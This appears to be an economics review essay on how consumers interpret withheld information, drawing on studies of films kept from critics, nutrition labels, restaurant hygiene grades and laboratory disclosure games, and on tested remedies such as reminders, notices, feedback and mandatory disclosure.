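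In *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013) studied all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 US theatres between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them. The researchers ranked the films by average critic score on a scale from 0 to 100. They used regressions to compare withheld and reviewed films with similar ratings, budgets, advertising, stars, genres and numbers of theatres.

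| | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Films with complete data | 778 | 525 |
| Share that studios withheld | 6% | 18% |
| Average quality rank of withheld films | 13 | 24 |
| Extra opening-weekend revenue | 6% | 35% |

The premium for the earlier period is not statistically different from zero, so most of the evidence that moviegoers overrated withheld films comes from the later period. The average withheld film grossed $25 million, so a premium of 6 to 35 per cent is worth roughly $1.5 million to $8.8 million.

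Studios never withheld their best films, so a comparison with all reviewed films could mislead. Brown and colleagues therefore also compared withheld films with reviewed ones that had a similar estimated chance of being withheld. This raised the estimated premium for the whole decade to between 35 and 55 per cent, but they still found no significant premium in the earlier period.

If the premium comes from misreading silence, it should fade once people can learn how good the film is. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review*, which covers 856 films and finds a premium of 15 per cent, tests this in three later markets: UK cinemas, Mexican cinemas and US video rentals. It finds no premium in any of them, but the estimate for rentals has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the data can't rule out a rental premium as large as the one in US cinemas. The 2013 paper reports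 only that the premium was less pronounced abroad.

Viewers on IMDb rated withheld films about half a point lower, out of ten, than reviewed films of comparable quality, as one would expect if some of them had bought tickets because they overestimated the films.

Withholding a film from critics entirely may be the extreme case of a more common practice, delaying its reviews. Stephen Follows' *Does the timing of reviews predict whether a film is any good* reports that films with earlier reviews tend to have better scores. A sophisticated moviegoer could therefore take a late review as a sign of a weaker film, even before reading it.

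### Could something else explain the premium?

Disclosure costs too little to explain why studios withhold films from critics. According to the draft, a screening costs thousands of dollars, while the median film in the sample cost $35 million to make. Studios also show nearly all their films to test audiences, so they usually have a good idea of the quality.

The premium for withheld films is much the same when Brown and colleagues measure quality by audience ratings instead of critics' scores. So it probably doesn't arise just because critics punish studios by scoring withheld films unfairly low, which would make the films seem to earn more than their quality deserved.

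Fans of some genres might care less about critics. Comedies, thrillers and horror films made up 80 per cent of the withheld films in the draft's sample, compared with 54 per cent of all films. Critics and audiences also agreed less about withheld films, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.76 for reviewed ones. However, the correlation was about as low among reviewed films with low scores, so the lower figure for withheld films probably reflects their narrow range of quality.

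Many moviegoers may never notice whether critics have reviewed a film. The draft argues that such people would also miss the bad reviews of films that studios screened for critics, and would be just as disappointed by those films. This answers the objection for people who never read reviews, who should contribute nothing to the premium. It doesn't cover someone who would stay at home if she saw a bad review but doesn't notice when there are no reviews. She acts like a naive reader without having considered why the studio was silent. The box-office data cannot distinguish her from someone who notices the missing reviews but infers nothing from them.

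The hardest explanation to rule out is an unmeasured feature of the films. A trailer that makes an awful film look good would sell tickets and give the studio a reason to keep critics away. Brown and colleagues reply that studios should then spend more on marketing these films, but the withheld films with unusually expensive marketing had a smaller premium. This evidence is indirect because a good trailer need not cost more than a bad one. A misleading trailer would also disappoint audiences and sell fewer tickets once word spread, so this explanation fits the audience ratings and the later markets as well as naivety does.

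Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a causal effect. Studios choose which films to withhold, and may choose the ones that gain most from it. The premium for those films therefore doesn't show what would happen if a studio withheld a typical one.

### How many steps moviegoers take

To estimate what moviegoers believed, the 2013 paper uses a *cognitive hierarchy* model, in which people follow the unraveling argument for different numbers of steps:

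1. A moviegoer who takes no steps ignores the studio's choice and gives a withheld film a rank of 50.
2. One who takes a single step expects studios to withhold everything below 50, and guesses 25.
3. One who takes two steps expects a mixture of the first two types. She works out their average guess, assumes that studios withhold everything below it, and guesses half of that average.

Further steps work in the same way. The share of people at each step follows a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter, the average number of steps. If that average is 1.6, someone who takes two steps guesses about 17, and even those who take the most steps guess about 13, because they allow for everyone else's mistakes.

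For 2000–2005, the best estimate was an average of 1.6 steps, which is within the usual range in laboratory games. This estimate amounts to a belief that withheld films rank about 25, when their true average was 13, so the degree of naivety was about 0.32. For 2006–2009, the estimate was zero steps and a belief that withheld films rank 50, when their true average was 24, so the degree of naivety was 1.

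These estimates are imprecise. The first has a standard error of 9.9 steps, so it is compatible with almost any depth of reasoning. The second is the lowest value the model allows, yet it predicts a premium of only 18 per cent, when the regression found 35. A model of cursed moviegoers fitted to the draft's smaller sample gave a degree of naivety of 0.92, but it predicts a premium of 33 per cent, more than twice what the draft's regressions found. The direction of the moviegoers' error is therefore better established than its size.

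The model also implies that studios withheld too few films. If moviegoers assumed every withheld film had a rank of 25, a studio would gain by withholding any film ranked below 25, yet studios withheld only 6 per cent of films in those years. If moviegoers assumed a rank of 50, as in the later period, studios should have withheld about half their films, but they withheld 18 per cent. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios had overestimated how sophisticated their audiences were and were learning. Studios may instead have known which films would benefit from being withheld, and that most would not.

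### Salad dressing before and after compulsory labels

The US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made previously voluntary nutrition labels mandatory on most foods. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) used labels and supermarket scanner data to study the law's effect on salad dressings.

Before the law required labels, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not. Buyers could therefore infer that an unlabelled dressing was not low-fat, but not how much fat it contained, because fat content varied widely among unlabelled dressings. After the law took effect, sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly.

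This shows that voluntary labelling had not told buyers everything they wanted to know, but not that they had misread the missing labels. A sophisticated buyer would have expected an unlabelled dressing to have the average fat content of unlabelled dressings, and she too would have bought less of the fattest kind once she could identify it. A test for naivety would need to measure whether the previously unlabelled dressings lost sales as a group, after allowing for other changes in the market. If buyers had been sophisticated, the least fatty of these dressings should have gained sales.

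Labels can also prompt people to think about fat. A shopper who had never considered it would be closer to an unaware reader than a naive one, although her purchases might change in the same way. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff suggest in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference* that compulsory labels may at first affect what manufacturers produce more than what consumers choose. If a recipe changes along with its label, a change in sales reflects both.

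### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card after each hygiene inspection, with an A for scores of 90 or more, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others let restaurants choose for months. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie used this difference to compare compulsory and voluntary disclosure, with inspection results and tax records for 13,544 restaurants.

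Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Where display was compulsory, the cards raised revenue by 5.7 per cent for A restaurants and 0.7 per cent for B restaurants, while revenue fell by about 1 per cent for C restaurants. Where display was voluntary, A restaurants gained 3.3 per cent, and the effects for B and C restaurants did not differ significantly from the effect for A restaurants.

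If diners had treated an empty window as a sign of a bad grade, voluntary display should have hurt restaurants with bad grades. The lack of a clear penalty is consistent with naivety, but also with two other explanations. First, many windows were empty because inspectors had not yet visited. About 85 per cent of restaurants had no card to show on a typical day in the first quarter of 1998, though this fell to 4 per cent by the last quarter. Second, press coverage had stressed that display was compulsory, without explaining that many cities had left it voluntary. A diner who believed the coverage would not have thought an empty window was the restaurant's choice, and she might have been reasoning correctly from a false belief about the selection rule.

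Jin and Leslie also compared hygiene scores, which rose by 4.4 points under compulsory display and by 3.3 points under voluntary display. Restaurants in the voluntary cities may have improved because they expected diners to be suspicious of a missing card, or because they expected display to become compulsory. Jin and Leslie therefore do not treat the small difference as strong evidence for or against unraveling.

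### Clean restaurants that declined a grade

Since October 2011, restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, have been able to choose whether to receive a letter grade. An inspector asks the manager before each routine inspection, and the county posts the grade online. If the manager declines, the website lists the restaurant as "not participating". Anyone can still read the full inspection report and work out the grade, so Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, could calculate the grades that the restaurants that declined would have received.

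Managers accepted a grade in 58 per cent of about 65,000 inspections. The counts for each grade also show what a diner should infer from "not participating":

| | A | B | C or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers accepted the grade | 66% | 49% | 30% |
| Naive belief after silence | 62% | 30% | 9% |
| Sophisticated belief after silence | 49% | 36% | 14% |

Silence was only a mildly bad sign. A diner who fully followed the unraveling argument and assumed that a silent restaurant had a C or D would have been wrong 86 per cent of the time, while a naive diner would have been much closer to the truth.

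Within the A grade, the pattern reversed. Managers at 60 per cent of the cleanest A restaurants accepted the grade at their most recent inspection, compared with 67 per cent at the other A restaurants. Bederson and colleagues explain this by *countersignaling*, in which the best sellers stay silent to set themselves apart from good ones who are eager to disclose. An A covers both a spotless restaurant and one with three minor violations. A spotless restaurant that expects glowing reviews can decline the grade without being mistaken for a B, but a weaker A restaurant needs the grade to avoid that mistake.

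Data from the review site Yelp support this. Among A restaurants, 67 per cent of those that did not disclose had good reviews, compared with 49 per cent of those that did. There was no such difference among B restaurants, although there should have been one if good reviews simply made a grade unnecessary. Fear of a bad result doesn't explain the pattern either, because restaurants with more erratic records were no less likely to accept a grade.

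Countersignaling still leaves much of the silence unexplained, including that of a third of the weaker A restaurants. Accepting a grade was free, but someone had to find the manager and make a decision, and the default was no grade. Restaurants that accepted an online grade also did not always display it in their window. In one neighbourhood, a research assistant found that only 7 of 26 restaurants displayed a card, all with an A. Another 14 had accepted an online grade without displaying it, and 8 of those also had an A.

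The study has no data on how diners responded, so it cannot measure their naivety. It does show that inferring naivety from silence alone is risky. Of the inspections, 42 per cent led to no grade, but half of those restaurants had earned an A. An economist who assumed from the missing grades that restaurants were exploiting naive diners would have overlooked this.

### Experience and competition

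Moviegoers seem to have overrated what studios withheld, as students in the laboratory did with hidden numbers. Silence was also more common among worse products in both settings. But students with the highest number almost always reported it, whereas many of the cleanest restaurants in Maricopa did not ask for a grade. The students could not rely on a good reputation because their partners had no other source of information.

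The senders differ too. Students predicted readers' guesses accurately, but if the estimates are right, film studios were slow to notice how much they could gain, even though they had far more money at stake.

Laboratory readers guessed better when they got feedback after every round. Writing for VoxEU, Jin, Luca and Martin say that giving every consumer such feedback would cost too much in most markets. Moviegoers get it for the price of a ticket when they watch the film, yet the premium for withheld films grew over the decade. One likely reason is that a disappointed viewer may not know that the studio had kept critics away, so she learns that the film was bad but not what the studio's silence implied. Laboratory readers, by contrast, saw the blank report and the true number in the same round. Brown and colleagues also speculate that inexperienced viewers keep replacing those who have learned,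 since people aged 12 to 24 buy a third of all tickets. Studios make the same decision year after year, which may be why they seem to have learned more than their audiences.

Competition did not produce full disclosure in these markets either. The makers of low-fat dressings all labelled their products, but this did not tell buyers which unlabelled dressings had the most fat. In Maricopa, restaurants with more competitors nearby were less likely to accept a grade, by about 3 percentage points for every 100 additional restaurants in the same postal area. This is only a correlation, but it runs against the idea that competition forces sellers to disclose. Competition protects naive readers only when someone can expose the silent seller and benefits from doing so. A restaurant that displays its own A doesn't reveal that its neighbour got a C. Critics can reveal what a studio has hidden, but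 only after the opening weekend.

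## Tests of ways to help readers allow for selection

Experience and competition gave moviegoers and diners only patchy protection, so researchers have tried to help readers directly with reminders, notices, feedback, compulsory disclosure and explanations of the selection rule. A remedy can work for one reader and not another because readers make different mistakes. A visible-only reader forgets the hidden items, while a naive reader remembers them but assumes they are ordinary.

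### Reminders and placeholders

Enke tested the simplest remedy, a hint to pay attention to the balls that the computer did not show, in his experiment with six draws. For 72 subjects, the hint appeared in the instructions and on the decision screens. Another 75 did the same tasks in the same sessions without it.

| | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Average degree of naivety | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Median degree of naivety | 0.50 | 0.10 |

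In Enke's regressions, the hint reduced neglect by between 0.2 and 0.4, or about half of the neglect that selection had caused. The effect was also significant in an earlier version of the experiment, in which the average depended on fifteen draws. Subjects already knew the rule, so the hint gave them no new facts and must have worked by reminding them of the hidden draws.

How much loss the hint removes depends on how the improvement is spread across readers. If every reader is either sophisticated or fully neglectful, and average neglect falls from 0.50 to 0.30, then two in five neglectful readers changed their approach, and the loss due to neglect falls by 40 per cent. If every reader moved from 0.50 to 0.30, the loss would fall by 64 per cent. Payments were no higher with the hint (€12.18 on average, compared with €12.48 without it), but only one of each subject's sixteen decisions counted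 for payment, so luck could easily have hidden a gain.

Enke takes the remaining neglect as a sign that some subjects also struggle with the logic of selection. They may have remembered the hidden draws but valued them at 100 each, as a naive reader would. If half the subjects were visible-only, the rest were sophisticated, and the hint turned every visible-only reader into a naive one, the average on Enke's scale would have fallen to about 0.37. That is too close to 0.30 for a sample of this size to rule out this possibility.

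A placeholder is a more specific reminder, with one slot on the screen for each hidden item. Its effect should depend on whether the slot contains a value. In Enke's first task, the subject sees 130, 130, 150 and 70, and two low draws stay hidden. If blank slots make a visible-only reader remember those draws and value them at 100, the three readers should answer as follows:

| In place of the two hidden draws | Visible-only | Naive | Sophisticated |
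|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 113.3 | 103.3 |
| Two blank slots | 113.3 | 113.3 | 103.3 |
| Two slots marked 70 | 103.3 | 103.3 | 103.3 |

Blank slots remind a visible-only reader that there are hidden draws, which makes her a naive reader. They don't help a reader who is already naive, because she already knows about the hidden draws. Putting a value in each slot helps both readers, because someone else has inferred the hidden values for them.

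Enke's control group saw stand-in values on the screen, and the best-fitting degree of naivety was exactly zero for 80 per cent of participants. But they could not tell a stand-in of 70 from a genuine draw of 70. A designer who filled the gaps in a patient's file with estimates would have to label them, and doctors might then give the estimates less weight.

Asking readers to take longer looks less promising. Subjects who spent more time on a task neglected selection less, but the relationship was weak. If it were causal, a subject who fully neglected selection would need about four more minutes per task to reach the correct answer, compared with an average time of 48 seconds.

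### Notices that someone withheld a fact

The computer that hid draws in Enke's experiment had no motive for doing so. When a seller hides information, a notice can point out both that it is missing and that the seller chose to withhold it. Sah and Read, in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, tested several wordings of such a notice on people who imagined looking for a doctor online.

In the first experiment, 493 participants read that all doctors in a city had patient ratings from 0 to 100 on five dimensions, with averages between 78 and 85. They then saw four of one doctor's five ratings and estimated the fifth. They also rated the doctor's competence, credibility and integrity from 1 to 7.

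| Explanation for the missing rating | Average estimate | Average judgment of the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers removed it at random | 77.0 | 5.10 |
| The doctor did not provide it | 75.9 | 5.11 |
| The doctor refused to provide it | 70.4 | 4.48 |

The first two rows don't differ significantly, so participants treated a rating the doctor had not provided much like one that had gone missing by accident. Only the word "refused" clearly lowered the estimate, and it still stayed far above the zero that full unraveling would imply.

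A second experiment, with 1,104 participants, tested a blank placeholder. The hidden rating was for a doctor's trustworthiness, which ranged from 51 to 99 among doctors in the region. Some participants saw a profile with no trustworthiness row, while others saw the row with an empty box. The box made no significant difference to how likely they were to choose the doctor. Both groups were about as willing to choose him as people who saw a rating of 75, the middle of the range, which is what one would expect if blank slots leave readers naive.

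Participants found the doctor less appealing when told that he "did not provide" the rating, and less appealing still when told that he "refused to provide" it. Even so, refusing was better for him than disclosing a rating of 52, one of the worst in the region. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw the refusal put their chance of choosing him at 49 on average, compared with 35 for those who saw the rating.

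Sah and Read also asked half of the participants who saw no rating to estimate it before saying whether they would choose the doctor. This did not significantly change their choices. Across their six experiments, participants assumed the worst only when the notice was prominent and they could compare several profiles side by side.

The stronger notice may not have worked by improving people's reasoning. A refusal sounds rude or evasive, and participants may have marked the doctor down for his attitude. In the first experiment, the wording had its largest effect when the hidden rating was for trustworthiness and no significant effect when it was for availability. Sah and Read suggest that patients disagree about what good availability means, since a doctor who is hard to see may be in demand. But the same pattern would appear if participants disliked a doctor who refused. Estimates also varied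 much more after a refusal, which is consistent with only some participants drawing an inference from it.

Making readers more suspicious does not always make their estimates more accurate, either. The doctors in these two experiments were fictional, so the estimates could not be checked against true ratings. In Maricopa County, half of the restaurants that the website listed as "not participating" in hygiene grading had earned an A, so a harsher label would have moved many diners further from the truth. Wording that corrects naive readers in one market can mislead them in another where good sellers often stay silent too.

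### Why feedback worked in one experiment and failed in another

Enke gave 75 subjects six extra tasks before the usual eight. After each pair of extra tasks, they saw their own estimates, the true averages and how much money each estimate would have earned. They still neglected the hidden draws as much as subjects without feedback, and did not improve over the eight tasks. But in the game with a secret number from 1 to 5, readers who learned the number after every round made better guesses. Jin and colleagues conclude that many readers trust silence too much when they lack repeated feedback.

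Enke's subjects had plenty of evidence that they were wrong. In the eight tasks, a visible-only reader misses the true average by between 10 and 23 points, while chance in the hidden draws typically moves that average by only 3 or 4. But she guesses too high in the six tasks where her first draw is high and too low in the two where it is low. To learn from these errors, she has to sort them by her first guess and connect them to draws that she never sees, even afterwards. If she had not thought of those draws before the feedback, a single corrected average gives her little reason to do so.

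In the secret-number game, the visible-only reader sees a blank report, guesses the number, and then sees what it was. She only has to remember which numbers followed a blank, and needs no theory of why senders stay silent. Her habit of averaging what she has seen now gives the right answer, because she has seen the number behind every past blank.

She also sees enough silent rounds to detect her error. Readers without feedback overestimated hidden numbers by about 0.5, and the hidden numbers had a standard deviation of about 0.9. After about 13 silent rounds, an error of 0.5 would be twice the standard error of her running average. Senders were silent in about a third of rounds, so a reader who kept her role for all 45 rounds would see about 16 silences.

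Farina and colleagues gave readers fuller feedback than either of the other experiments did, showing them every ball the sender had drawn. Experienced readers still guessed too high after an A from a pool of fifty. Noise makes the right belief hard to learn here, because the urn is either red or yellow and one round gives little evidence of whether that belief is 0.55 or 0.64. A reader who simply counted urn colours would need about 120 rounds with that display before the difference reached two standard errors.

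These comparisons suggest that feedback works when it arrives soon, reveals the hidden item itself and isn't too noisy. The experiments also differ in other ways, such as task and length, so they don't isolate these causes. An experimenter could isolate them by repeating Enke's feedback treatment and showing the hidden draws alongside the true average.

Feedback can itself be selective. Esponda and Vespa's voters never learned the quality of projects that the majority rejected, so more of the same feedback would have given them a larger sample that was still biased.

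Seeing other people's answers did not help much either. In the earlier version of his experiment, Enke showed subjects the estimates of two others who had received the same selected information and let them revise their own, but they rarely did. A different estimate could have prompted them to look for something they had missed, but they appear to have been confident in their own approach.

### What compulsory disclosure can fix

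A law can spare readers the need to interpret silence by forbidding it. How much this helps depends on how many items the sender can choose from. Suppose every reader in the urn game is naive and the sender may show one ball. He would rather show nothing than a C or a D, because a naive reader's belief in red stays at 0.50 after silence. A law that makes him show a ball has these effects on her expected loss:

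| Balls drawn | Voluntary disclosure | The sender must show one ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.221 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| 50 | 0.350 | 0.350 |

The law helps when the sender has only one ball, but a sender with more balls would almost always show a good one anyway. Farina and colleagues found in their experiment that senders with ten or fifty balls voluntarily filled nearly all of their slots. Such a law therefore does little about cherry-picking, which they find often distorts more than concealment does.

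The law can also prevent useful omissions. If a regulation required an algorithm to report on one feature of every house, the algorithm would have to report "no damp" or "sound roof" for a house with neither defect, which misleads a naive reader more than silence does. A rule that counts items treats a designer who omits information to avoid misleading someone the same as a seller who omits it to hide bad news.

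Even a law that requires senders to disclose every relevant fact leaves them free to choose how to present it. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin ran a game in which senders had to report their private information truthfully but could make the report as complex as they liked. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and profited because readers made systematic mistakes in assessing them.

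The earlier model of sellers with qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1 helps to explain the temptation. Suppose a law makes every seller report his quality, and one reader in ten cannot follow a complicated report and guesses 1/2. The other readers work out the truth. A seller of quality q who complicates his report then produces an average guess of

0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × q

This is higher than q whenever q is below 1/2, so all sellers in that range have a reason to complicate their reports. If sellers could stay silent instead, and one reader in ten were naive, only sellers below 0.09 would have a reason to do so, because the other readers would treat silence as bad news. Readers who can follow a complicated report have no need to penalize it, since they already know the truth.

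In this example, the law harms the readers who cannot follow complicated reports, who are the people it most needs to protect. Their loss rises from 0.019 when sellers can stay silent to 0.042 under the law, the same as if they had seen no report from anyone in the lower half. The law would work if these readers treated complexity as a bad sign, because sellers would then have to simplify their reports for the same reason that they disclose when readers distrust silence.

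The two versions of the paper differ on why readers fail to protect themselves. The 2018 draft says that readers correctly inferred what the use of complexity implied but were too confident in their ability to assess the reports. The published version allows for either overconfidence or naivety about why senders use complexity. A warning that complicated reports often contain bad news might help a naive reader. An overconfident reader already knows this but believes she has read the report correctly, so she needs a simpler report. A regulator could require one by prescribing the format as well as the content.

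### When prices respond

Sellers may change their prices when the law changes what buyers believe, so buyers who learn more may also pay more. Ispano and Schwardmann's *Cursed Consumers and the Effectiveness of Consumer Protection Policies* studies markets in which buyers underestimate what a seller's silence implies. A small example shows why such buyers may not gain from compulsory disclosure.

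Suppose two sellers with no production costs compete on price. One proves that his product is worth 10 to every buyer. The other stays silent because his is worth only 2, but naive buyers value it at 8. The silent seller can cut his price to near zero, so the first seller can charge naive buyers no more than about 2 without losing them. They buy from him and gain about 8. If buyers then learn through a disclosure law that the silent seller's product is worth 2, the first seller can raise his price to about 8, and the buyers gain only about 2.

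The law corrects the naive buyers' belief but costs them 6. Their mistake had helped them by making the rival look like a better alternative, and it had done no harm because none of them bought from him. The result would be different if the silent seller were the only one in the market, because naive buyers would overpay. A test of compulsory disclosure should therefore record prices and purchases as well as beliefs.

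A regulator can also restrict what the sender knows about the reader. A firm that has personal data can pick the facts most likely to persuade a particular customer. In their theoretical study *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani show that both the firm and the customer can benefit from this. Requiring a firm to get consent before it collects such data helps customers only under conditions involving weak or uneven competition, unwary customers and firms that can charge different people different prices.

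### Explaining the selection rule

Even when a sender remains free to choose what to show, a designer or regulator can tell readers how the sender chooses. In the virtual-urn experiment, where a computer hid most of the blue balls, telling subjects only that some draws were missing removed 18 per cent of the error in their average guess, while explaining the full rule for hiding draws removed 87 per cent.

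Enke's subjects also knew their selection rule, which was harder to apply, and many still neglected the hidden draws. Explaining the rule gives readers what they need to calculate correctly, but doesn't ensure that they will.

The secret-number game shows how much work may remain. A reader who sees how often senders hid each number, from 89 per cent of the time for a 1 to 3 per cent for a 5, still has to combine the rates:

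(0.89 × 1 + 0.58 × 2 + 0.18 × 3 + 0.06 × 4 + 0.03 × 5) / 1.74 = 1.71

In a draft from April 2015, Jin and colleagues reported that readers made better inferences when they saw how often senders disclosed each number. The abstract of the 2021 article omits this result and mentions only repeated feedback, so the evidence for showing the rates is weak. Telling readers that hidden numbers have averaged about 1.7 would be simpler. It would help a naive reader in the same way as a placeholder with a value, as long as senders did not respond by changing their behaviour.

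### Fixing the rule in advance

If the sender commits to which items he will show before he sees the facts, readers can infer nothing from his choice. In the urn game, a regulator could require him to show the first ball he draws. Naive and sophisticated readers would then both have an expected loss of 0.193, whatever the size of the pool. With a pool of fifty, this is slightly more than half of what a naive reader loses when the sender shows his best ball.

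The requirement helps a sophisticated reader little when there are ten balls. It hurts her when there are four, because she can no longer learn from the sender's failure to find a better ball. With four balls, it lowers the average loss only if about half or more of readers are naive.

A designer who wants to help and commits to a fixed list also gives up the main advantage of highlighting, which is showing different features for different cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how people interpret the algorithm's choices. None of these experiments tested how people judge a house or a patient from features an algorithm picked for that case, and the readers in Guo and Spiess's housing study were simulated.

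A direct test would show all readers the same facts and change only what they know about how the facts were chosen. Two groups could see the same three features of the same house. The experimenter would tell one group that the software shows these features for every house, and the other that it chose them for this house because they would be the most useful. Both statements could be true if the experimenter ran two versions of the software and used only houses for which both showed the same features. A naive reader would give the same estimate in either group, so any difference would measure what people infer from the choice. The experimenter would also have to calculate how large the difference should be, because people told that an algorithm singled out three features may read too much into its choice.
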